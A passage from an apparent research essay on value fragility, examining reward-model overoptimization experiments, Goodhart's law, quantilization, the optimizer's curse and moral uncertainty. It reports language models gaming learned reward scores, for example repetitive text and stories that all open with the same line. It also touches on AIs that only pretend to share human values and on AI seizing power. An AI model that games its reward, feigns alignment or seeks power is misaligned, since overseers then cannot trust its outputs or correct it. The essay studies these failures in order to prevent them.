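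A wide miss isn't always worth exactly 0. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* (2026) argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity might fight a long war against people and then use the survivors as people use animals. But a paperclip maximizer has reason to stop using minds once it can make more paperclips without them. An optimizer with the faulty theory of preferences has craving minds as its goal, so it will make as many as it can.

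### How the weight on suffering changes the verdict

Suppose a civilization can either pursue a theory about minds or leave the universe empty. If it pursues the theory, it will either succeed and fill the universe with rich lives, or make the mistake about suffering and fill it with craving minds. The table shows how many times as likely as that mistake success must be for pursuing the theory to be better than leaving the universe empty, for different weights on suffering in true value.

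| True weight on suffering | Rich lives | Craving minds | Chances of success needed per chance of the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 6 | None |
| 1 | 9 | −18 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | −138 | 28 |
| 10 | 0 | −288 | No number is enough |

At a weight of 0.2, the near miss is still a mostly great future, far better than paperclips. At a weight of 5, the civilization should pursue the theory only if it is very confident of avoiding the mistake. At a weight of 10, even success is no better than an empty universe. Someone who accepts that weight has a reason to prefer paperclips regardless of the risk of a near miss, although better technology might make rich lives possible without the suffering.

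Tomasik gives a similar calculation for a reversed sign. Suppose that by default the future would contain one-millionth of the suffering it could contain. Adding concern about suffering to an AI's values could prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed sign would produce the maximum. So if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, adding the concern increases expected suffering. If the chance is 1 in 30,000, the expected suffering from a reversal is about 33 times the default amount. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering does good overall, at least among people who can research such questions, but is less sure that anyone should try to write it into an AI.

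The calculation is different for someone who wants to maximize happiness and doesn't worry much about suffering. Most possible futures contain little happiness, so a reversal that minimized it would lose almost nothing compared with the default, while success could gain an enormous amount. A classical utilitarian is between these positions. If the worst feasible future is as bad as the best is good, a 1 in 30,000 chance of it barely lowers expected value. If the worst is worth −10,000 on a scale where the best is worth 1, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration, the same chance lowers expected value by a third of the value of the best feasible future.

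The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to give AI human values, and zero if people succeed perfectly, so it peaks somewhere in between. Whether more alignment work raises or lowers this risk depends on which side of the peak humanity is on. Tomasik doesn't conclude that people should stop this work, but thinks those worried about near misses can probably do more good by studying how to prevent them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

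## Whether learned approximations of value fail more gently

In Yudkowsky's and Tomasik's examples, the theory has an identifiable flaw: a missing component, a wrong concept of a happy mind or a reversed sign. Katja Grace doubts that values learned from data would go wrong this way. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares human values to human faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, and a person listing human values from memory may leave out boredom. But an AI trained on many photographs doesn't leave out noses. On a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, Grace found almost no oddly shaped faces, though one had been neon green goo. On this view, Yudkowsky's examples of omitted components imply little about the small errors a learned approximation would have.

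Grace expects those errors to shrink as the number of examples grows. If people also learn their values largely from examples, developers could probably make an AI's training more accurate than the human process. Grace also couldn't describe a disastrous value system that is very close to human values and that training might plausibly produce. For example, it isn't clear that an AI would cause a catastrophe if it valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy. In an earlier essay, Grace suggested that people might recognize the result as a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one they could have imagined after long thought. All this assumes that developers avoid creating an AI that only pretends to have learned their values.

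Earlier sections describe small errors that could be disastrous. For example, a theory that gives pleasure 1% too much weight and treats all goods as interchangeable leads to a worthless future, but a learner would reject it if its examples included enough lives with a lot of pleasure and no friendship. Grace's argument is strong for errors that the data can correct. It is weaker for the looping experience in the hedonium device, since there are no examples of it to learn from.

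### Typical faces and the most face-like image

Critics of the analogy replied that it compares two different tasks. A portrait generator produces typical faces, whereas a civilization that optimizes a theory looks for the outcome with the highest score. The equivalent task for faces would be to search all possible images for the one that a network that recognizes faces rates most face-like. The critics expect that image to look nothing like a person, even if the network handles ordinary photographs almost perfectly. Researchers can also make a network confidently mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. They call such inputs adversarial examples.

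Suppose a learned theory is badly wrong about one typical outcome in a million, and scores that outcome above every good one. A process that produces a typical outcome will go wrong one time in a million. If the process instead searches n typical outcomes for the highest score, it will go wrong with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. With the same theory, that probability is 0.01% for a search of 100 outcomes, 63% for a million, and practically 100% for a trillion.

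Maier and colleagues expect some such errors to persist however large models and datasets become, because many functions fit the same examples and training favours simple ones that rely on shortcuts. A network that learned to recognize insects from nature photographs, for example, may associate foliage with insects and fail on an insect against an unusual background. A learned theory of value might rely on laughter in the same way, and an optimizer could then produce laughter without anyone being happy.

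Defenders of the analogy answered that nobody makes portraits by maximizing a face score. Image generators combine a model of what pictures are usually like with guidance toward the requested content. An AI could plan in a similar way, by looking for good futures among those that are typical according to its model. That would probably avoid most adversarial examples, but the AI would sometimes choose a more typical future over a better one, and the best futures may be unlike anything in the data. This defence denies premise 2 of the argument for value fragility, since the AI no longer selects outcomes far from the familiar ones, but it does not challenge premise 3.

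### A larger model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimization against a learned score gets stronger. They studied reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score corresponds to the adopted theory, and the gold score to true value.

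They optimized in two ways. One was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the original ones. The gain in the gold score was approximately

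R = d(α − βd) for the best of n answers, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α measures how fast optimization improves results at first, and β measures how fast the errors undo that improvement. The researchers chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. KL divergence is the square of d, so the gain is gone at four times the divergence at the peak. If picking the best of 100 answers reached the peak, the formula implies that picking the best of about 5 million would be no better than picking one at random. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond these points both formulas fall without limit, though nobody knows whether they still hold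 there.

Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, β fell as the proxies grew, while α stayed nearly constant. If α is 1, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4 and raises the gold score at the peak from 1.4 to 2.5. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons brought none.

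These results support part of Grace's case. Optimizing for the imperfect proxies improved the answers for quite a while, and better proxies could be optimized further and produced larger gains. But the gold score eventually fell, so a learned score that fails gently at first can still fail badly with more optimization.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the truth. The formula that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as answer length.

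### Why the gold score falls

In the model of Goodhart's law where true value and error are independent and normally distributed, stronger selection on the proxy always raises expected true value. Gao and colleagues conclude that this model can't explain the fall in their curves, which they attribute mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

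Heavy-tailed errors could also make the gold score fall, as the theorems on selection showed. Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of them in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random sequences roughly followed a normal curve, and so did the larger model's scores for the chat model's texts. The larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

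Random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, so they also searched for the sequence with the highest score. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. But the chat model has only about a 1 in 10⁵⁸² chance of producing that sequence. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 19 bits from the original, the same as picking the best of 1.7 million answers, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. If the scores had a heavy tail, a much smaller divergence would have produced a much larger rise.

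If errors had thin tails and were independent of true value, harder optimization should never have hurt. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the most likely explanation for the earlier curves is that the errors depend on true value, and that the answers a proxy overrates most tend to be bad. They mention other possibilities, including that their search may have missed a heavy tail because it covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

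Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors could be heavy-tailed even when scores are thin-tailed, because heavy tails in true value and error could cancel out, but they consider this unusual. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications, and the evidence from two reward models for text is a small start.

### More data and better judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached at any strength of selection. This peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally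 well, but √M and M fitted far worse.

They also prove an upper limit on the gain in true value:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true value among answers, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the data allow a gain of at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. So 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit at all.

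Grace is right that errors shrink with more data, but on this account a civilization would need enormous amounts of data to make much stronger optimization worthwhile. The proof assumes that the values of different answers are independent, as Marklund and colleagues assumed for outcomes, whereas real networks generalize between answers. The experimental results still matched the theory's curve, but Aouad and colleagues fitted the curve's height and slope to the data, so the experiment tested only its shape.

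Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether a more accurate judge is also a better target for optimization. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit users' votes on short stories. They trained smaller judges to agree with it, then trained language models to write stories those judges preferred. Some judges gave a verdict at once, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often about stories by human writers. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the reasoning judges produced stories whose gold-model ratings peaked lower. Those ratings then fell by an average of 130 Elo points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the other judges. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold model would prefer the peak version to the final one about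 68% of the time with the reasoning judges and 59% with the others.

One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on about 83% of human stories. The writer it trained peaked at 803 points and ended at 501. A judge of the same size without reasoning training agreed with the gold model only 60% of the time, but its writer scored 542 at the point where the first writer ended. In another test, a judge with 79% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82% accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary stories was therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would hold up under optimization. The average-error examples suggested the same about ethical theories.

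Larger judges did help. With a 4-billion-parameter writer and judges that gave immediate verdicts, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one.

The evidence on stronger optimizers is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that writers of two sizes peaked at about the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues found that with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, a writer of the same size peaked around step 320 of training and one twice as large peaked around step 130. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which more capable agents often got higher scores on a flawed reward and lower true reward. It also cites a finding that, in methods without a separate reward model, a model of 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one of 1 billion. In those methods one model is in effect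 both writer and judge, so the larger writer may have benefited from a better judge.

The result most troubling for the analogy with faces comes from one of the experiments with an immediate-verdict judge, where 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The judge compares two stories written for the same prompt, so it can't detect that stories for other prompts begin identically. The gold model also compares stories in pairs, and it rated these highly. This is close to Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, but here boredom was missing because of the form of the data, not because someone forgot to write it down. More comparisons of the same form wouldn't supply it. The generated portraits had noses because the photographs showed them, but data about human values may leave out some features entirely, especially features of a whole society or future that no single judgment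 covers.

Fresh data can correct some errors that optimization exposes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add βd log k to the gold score if α and β stayed the same. Going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but with diminishing gains.

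### From learned scores to ethical theories

The gold models were also learned approximations. In the story experiments, the gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and the judges learned from its verdicts, so they probably inherited some of its mistakes. When Raychev and colleagues had another, much larger model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the immediate-verdict judges in only 42. The gold model may also misjudge the strange texts that optimization produces. Part of the measured fall could therefore be the gold model's error, while other losses could go unmeasured because the gold model misses the same flaws as the proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want, which is the problem at issue for an ethical theory.

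The optimization was also mild. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers is only about 16 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure, and the baseline is texts that a language model would write anyway, not every possible arrangement of matter. In the story experiments, weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model by a factor of 50 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so harder optimization was still helping over that range. So the experiments cover the rise and the beginning of the fall in true value, but they don't show whether it would eventually level off near the value of an average outcome or drop far below it.

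The third difference is that networks and theories make different kinds of error. A network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and its score can have accidental spikes almost anywhere. Hedonism has few parts, so it can't have nearly as many unrelated errors, but one wrong boundary can misclassify a whole category of experience. Errors in a theory may also be harder to notice. Anyone can see the mistake when a language model maximizes a flawed score by writing "easily easily easily!", but a committed hedonist would regard a universe of looping pleasure as the theory's greatest success.

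The experiments apply more directly to a civilization that adopts no written theory and instead optimizes a learned model of human moral judgment. In that case, Grace's utopia is plausible if the civilization stops optimizing near the peak, but Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the peak in advance. Gao and colleagues could see it in their experiments because they had a gold model. The learned model's own score would not reveal the peak, because it would keep rising afterward.

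## Optimizing less, or allowing for one's own error

A civilization that can't identify the best outcome could stop optimizing early. The argument's second premise, that the choice ends up far from familiar cases, would then no longer hold. Alternatively, the civilization could optimize fully for a better target that accounts for the likely errors in its theory.

### Stopping short of the maximum

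Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, suggests that people aim to do most of the good they can, but not quite all of it. He argued for this in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He returned to the subject after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to give it away.

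Ord gives the example of a swimmer who starts to take training seriously. At first the swimmer eats better, feels healthier and still has time for friends. But once the swimmer goes from 80% effort to 100%, the only ways left to save a few seconds are ones the swimmer had avoided, such as dropping friends, risking injury or taking steroids. An optimizer takes its best opportunities first, so the last ones help a little with the target and may do great damage to everything else. That damage wouldn't count if speed were all that mattered, but when the target is subtly incomplete, the last bit of optimization can do far more harm than good.

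Suppose a civilization divides 100 units of resources between pleasure (p) and friendship (f). Its theory counts only pleasure, with diminishing returns, so an outcome's score is √p. The outcome's true value is √(p × f).

| Share of the maximum score | Units spent on pleasure | Share of the best true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 71% | 50 | 100% |
| 80% | 64 | 96% |
| 90% | 81 | 78% |
| 95% | 90 | 59% |
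| 99% | 98 | 28% |
| 100% | 100 | 0% |

The last 5% of the score costs 59% of the best true value, which is everything the civilization had left.

This works only because the civilization spends what it saves on friendship. If it stopped at 95% and left the other 10 units idle, the true value would be zero. Ord's swimmer has friends to go back to, but an optimizer that knows only its theory has no reason to spend the remainder on something the theory doesn't count. A rule that accepts any future with at least 95% of the maximum score doesn't help either. In the earlier example of the overrated trance, a world with no trance gets 99% of the maximum and a world of nothing but trance gets 100%, so the rule permits both.

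The value of the remainder also depends on which ethical theory is true. Hedonists who stop at 95% would convert 19 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies and leave a billion for other ways of life. A billion galaxies is plenty if value has a low upper limit, but would provide only 5% of the best possible value if value is linear in resources.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument in 2022. He called maximization perilous for anyone who isn't sure they're maximizing the right thing, and pointed out that effective altruists try to maximize something they disagree about and can't define or measure. He was mostly worried about bad conduct. It is debatable whether utilitarianism favours keeping inconvenient promises, and if even a fifth of utilitarians decided that it didn't, their community would be noticeably dishonest. Karnofsky thought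 effective altruists mostly avoided this because they were moderate people with mixed values, and gave their ideas little credit for it. After FTX collapsed, he wrote that he would now be less reassuring on that point.

Ord acknowledges that moderation has a drawback. A theory that departs from current moral beliefs is riskier to follow, but it is also less likely to contain the prejudices of its time. A slave-owning society that followed a theory of human equality only as far as felt comfortable might have kept its slaves.

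Carlsmith asks why, leaving uncertainty aside, a civilization would want any such restraint, since a less optimized outcome is worse by its own standards. An outcome that scores lower on the civilization's theory can in fact be better, but a civilization that knew where this happened would correct its theory and go on optimizing. It has a reason to stop early only if it suspects an error that it can't find.

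### Choosing at random from the better options

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a form of restraint that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative to a maximizer is a "quantilizer", which works like this:

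1. Take a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a careful person might take in the same situation.
2. Rank these actions by their score on the adopted theory.
3. Keep the top fraction q, and choose one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Discarding everything below the top fraction makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as it was before. So if c is any kind of harm that can't be negative,

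expected c for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c for the trusted distribution.

A quantilizer can limit the risk of harm even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. In the earlier railway example with 20 switches, a maximizer was certain to cause a crash if its theory gave the top score to the one setting that causes it. If the trusted distribution treats all of the million or so settings as equally likely, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that setting.

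But the quantilizer also misses most of the very best actions. Suppose scores follow a normal curve, and true value is the score minus a hidden harm that averages 0.001 across the trusted actions.

| Actions kept | Average score | Highest possible expected harm | Lowest possible expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
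| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The guarantee is strongest somewhere between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. The best of a trillion actions would score 7.1, so a civilization whose theory was right would give up more than half of the possible gain by stopping there. According to *When to use quantilization*, the method is the best choice if some fairly common actions do much better than a typical one. Otherwise, imitating the trusted distribution is usually better.

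The guarantee weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If a quantilizer keeps the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions become 10 billion times as likely as they were before this selection. To avoid this, it would have to choose among whole plans instead of single actions.

A bigger problem for a civilization is finding a distribution to trust. People have long experience of choosing investments but none of deciding what to do with a galaxy. The bound also limits expected harm only to a multiple of the harm the trusted distribution already does. If ordinary human choices lead to something as bad as slavery or factory farming, a quantilizer that imitates them may lead to it too, and the bound allows this to happen more often.

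### The optimizer's curse

Quantilization applies the same precaution to all high scores, however reliable each one is. An agent could instead estimate the likely error in each score, correct for it, and choose the option with the highest corrected score.

Some correction is necessary because the top-scoring option tends to be worth less than its score, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. The gap is smaller when the options really differ in value, because the best one then needs less luck to come first. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction fixed a simulation mistake that had affected the figures for this effect,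 but the pattern remained.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward what one would have expected before making it. If true value and errors both follow normal curves,

corrected value = m + (score − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of true value among the options, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in this option's score. If σ is the same for every option, the correction lowers the high scores without changing the ranking, as in the earlier model of Goodhart's law. But a theory is probably less reliable about strange futures than about familiar ones, and then the ranking can change.

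Suppose m is 0 and τ is 1. A future of rich human lives scores 3 with σ = 0.5, so its corrected value is 2.4. A future of hedonium scores 10 with σ = 5, so its corrected value is 0.38, and the civilization chooses the rich lives. If it believed that σ for hedonium was 1, hedonium's corrected value would be 5 and it would choose hedonium. The decision depends on whether σ for hedonium is above or below about 1.8, and the civilization has no experience from which to estimate that σ.

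With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score can be a reason to reject an option. In the earlier example with power-law errors, selecting ever higher scores drove expected true value down toward 0.5. A civilization that knew the distributions would instead look for a score of 1.05, the score of a perfect outcome (worth 1) with the smallest possible error (0.05). The expected true value is about 0.975 at that score and about 0.54 at a score of 10. Searching more outcomes would do no harm, since it would only help the civilization find a score closer to 1.05.

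If a civilization's beliefs about its own errors are accurate, and it chooses the option with the highest expected true value given everything it knows, then more options can't make it worse off on average, because it can ignore the extra ones. So the best answer to Carlsmith's puzzle may be that a civilization should optimize as hard as it likes, but for expected true value instead of value according to its favourite theory.

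### Doubt about which theory is true

An ethical theory has no obvious σ, so a more natural way to allow for error is to divide one's confidence among several theories, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. Ord gives the example of killing a million people to save a million and one. Under utilitarianism this might be equivalent to saving one life, but under every other theory it is wrong. Ord says he would never be tempted to do it, since nobody knows which theory is right.

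Even slight doubt can prevent a total loss when the theory scores the options almost equally. In the earlier example, the trance scored 1.01 per unit of resources and rich lives scored 1.00. If the civilization thinks there is at least a 1% chance that the trance is worthless, the trance's expected value falls below 1.00, so the civilization chooses the rich lives. But if hedonism implies that hedonium is a thousand times as valuable as rich lives, the civilization would choose rich lives only if it were more than 99.9% sure that hedonium was worthless. If it were only 99% sure, it would convert everything to hedonium, even though it thought there was a 99% chance of losing everything of value.

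The comparison also assumes a common scale of value for both theories, which neither theory provides. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much this matters by dividing confidence equally among three utilitarian theories that differ in whether value has an upper or lower limit.

| | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
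| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

They compare two options. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

The obvious method is to average the numbers in the table, treating the near-best future as the best and the dystopia as the worst. The safe option is then worth 0.53 and the ambitious one −333, almost entirely because of the −10,000. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that implausible, because the size of the gap depends on how much of the universe people can reach. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began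 to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the influence of the theory with no limits to less than a billionth of what it was.

Another method matches the theories in pairs. The theory with no limits and the theory with only an upper limit both treat twice as much suffering as twice as bad, so they plausibly agree on how bad the worst future is. Matching them on that value multiplies every number in the first column by 10,000. The two theories with an upper limit agree about good futures, so their numbers don't change. The safe option is now worth 167 and the ambitious one 1,667.

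MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a statistical method, which rescales the theories so that the values of outcomes have the same variance under each. They report that the safe option then comes out only slightly ahead of the ambitious one. But this result depends on which outcomes are used to calculate the variance. If one uses only the four outcomes in the table and weights them equally, the ambitious option comes out about 30% ahead.

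They don't firmly conclude which method is right. But on the methods they find most plausible, the stakes in choices among futures better than extinction are highest under the theory with no limits. Someone uncertain among the three theories will therefore tend to judge such futures much as a believer in that theory would, and so will count few of them as mostly great.

Averaging theories doesn't always lead to a compromise either. Suppose a civilization is 60% confident in hedonism and 40% confident in a theory on which only rich lives have value, and the best future under each theory is worthless under the other. If value is linear in resources under both theories, and their best futures count equally, each unit of resources has an expected value of 0.6 as hedonium and 0.4 as rich lives. The civilization therefore puts everything into hedonium, with a 40% chance of losing all value. If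 value instead grows with the square root of resources under both theories, the best division is 69% to hedonium and 31% to rich lives, which achieves 83% of the best possible value if hedonism is true and 55% if the other theory is.

### Errors in the allowance for error

A combined theory is still a scoring function, so it can be slightly mistaken too. Suppose the civilization gives the true theory T a weight of p and some combination of rivals O a weight of 1 − p. It then maximizes pT + (1 − p)O. Let a be the future it chooses and t the truly best one. Since a scores at least as high as t,

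T(t) − T(a) ≤ ((1 − p)/p) × (O(a) − O(t)).

Suppose the most anyone can lose is 1. If the rival theories' scores for different futures never differ by more than 1, putting a weight of 0.9 on the true theory limits the loss to 0.11. If their scores can differ by 100, the limit rises to 11, which is no protection because it exceeds the largest possible loss. A civilization can therefore be 90% confident in the right theory and still lose everything because it scored a rival theory on too large a scale.

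It is also in trouble if the true theory isn't on its list, since p is then zero. Adding theories reduces this risk, but they may all share a blind spot, as every moral theory in a slave-owning society might.

Engineers sometimes handle unknown quantities by choosing the option whose worst result, over some range of possibilities, is the least bad. A civilization could do the same with ethical theories. It would have to choose which theories to include, though, and including a single theory under which every ambitious future is very bad could rule them all out.

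A civilization that suspects its definition of pleasure may be wrong can allow for that, so the argument works only if the civilization makes a mistake it doesn't suspect or whose importance it badly underestimates. The civilization that filled the universe with hedonium in the first example had no doubts about its definition. Some doubt would have helped, but the more valuable it believed hedonium to be than the alternatives, the more doubt it would have needed.

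### Whether powerful agents would optimize that hard

The argument also requires an agent that optimizes intensely for one kind of outcome, and Carlsmith doubts that advanced AIs have to be like this. The usual example of an AI that maximizes paperclips further assumes that the AI has a single goal, that it values each additional unit of resources equally, and that its goal covers the whole future. An AI that got 99% of what it wanted from a small amount of resources would have much less to gain by taking the galaxies.

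One argument for expecting agents to be maximizers is that an agent without a single consistent scoring function can lose out through its own choices, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. In a later essay, Carlsmith replies that the relevant theorems don't deal with time, so they don't rule out an agent that refuses to lie today even though this will lead it to tell five lies tomorrow. Being exploitable may also do an agent little harm. A person who wants to succeed in life often does better to take a class in public speaking than to make their preferences perfectly consistent.

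Companies want AIs that can pursue results over several years, such as making money for a business, but Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that want to optimize all future galaxies. An AI could instead pursue long-term results only when instructed to, and the instructions could include limits.

Limits of this kind may tolerate error better than goals do. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing pictures of cats, where a slightly odd concept of a cat matters less than it does in producing the most cat-like image possible. In this essay he accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a nearly worthless world, but argues that nobody has made a comparable case that slightly wrong limits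 lead to disaster.

The difference is smaller if the AI has a strong goal that conflicts with its limits. Suppose its concept of dishonesty misses one dishonest plan in a thousand. A plan chosen for unrelated reasons will rarely be one of those. But if a thousand dishonest plans would help the AI reach its goal, and the misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will fail to recognize at least one as dishonest. Carlsmith calls this one of the two biggest problems for the approach. The other is how much weight to give the limits. If they count for too little, the AI will break them when it has strong enough reasons to, and if they count for too much, it may be too cautious to be useful. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down chances to seize power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives.

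AI companies now describe how their models should behave in roughly these terms. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour, in October 2026. It lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that models should also stay correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Before the revision, OpenAI had written that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously.

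Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks the models to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions restrict only a model's own actions. For instance, a model must never help with a biological weapons attack, but it doesn't have to do whatever would best prevent one.

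These documents describe how models are meant to behave, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI admitting that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Such rules leave the choice of goals mostly to people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct the models within them, and users do so within the developers' limits. OpenAI argues that if its models obeyed only the instructions the company considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. But people can also hold slightly mistaken theories, and an AI that reliably follows instructions would let them optimize much harder than they could on their own.

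## What the argument implies about other people's values

The general argument for value fragility also applies to the differences between one person's values and another's. Carlsmith explores this implication in *An even deeper atheism*. Suppose true value is what Alice would endorse after full reflection, and the adopted theory is Bob's. They agree about most everyday choices but disagree about something, so the argument's premises apply to them. If something optimized the reachable universe as hard as possible for Bob's values, the result should be worth about as much to Alice as a universe of paperclips.

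The usual reasons for distrusting AIs seem to apply to Bob too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the first artificial minds to be tangles of makeshift parts, whose final goals depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith points out that human minds look much like this. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions expose false beliefs, but nothing similar exposes a consistent set of bad values. The same is true of people. Human values are also partly selfish. If Alice wants pleasure and status for Alice, and Bob wants them for Bob, their ideal futures differ even if they have identical personalities.

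The argument also applies within a single life. Reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion may slightly change a person's values, and on this reasoning they would then build a future that their earlier self would consider nearly worthless. At the extreme, this implies that the future will be good only if one particular person, exactly as they are at this moment, becomes its dictator. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. In the replies to the essay, under the title *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one reader says they wouldn't trust even their present self with unlimited power, because power corrupts and they only know how to reflect well among equals.

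Anyone who finds the conclusion incredible has to say which premise fails for people, and then check whether it also fails in other cases. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives one possible reason to treat AIs differently, which is that they differ from people much more than people differ from one another. That may be a good reason to worry more about AIs, but it isn't a reason to worry about slightly mistaken ethical theories, because people hold those theories and they differ in ordinary human ways. If ordinary human differences are mostly harmless even under extreme optimization, then most slight moral errors are too.

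### Agreement after reflection

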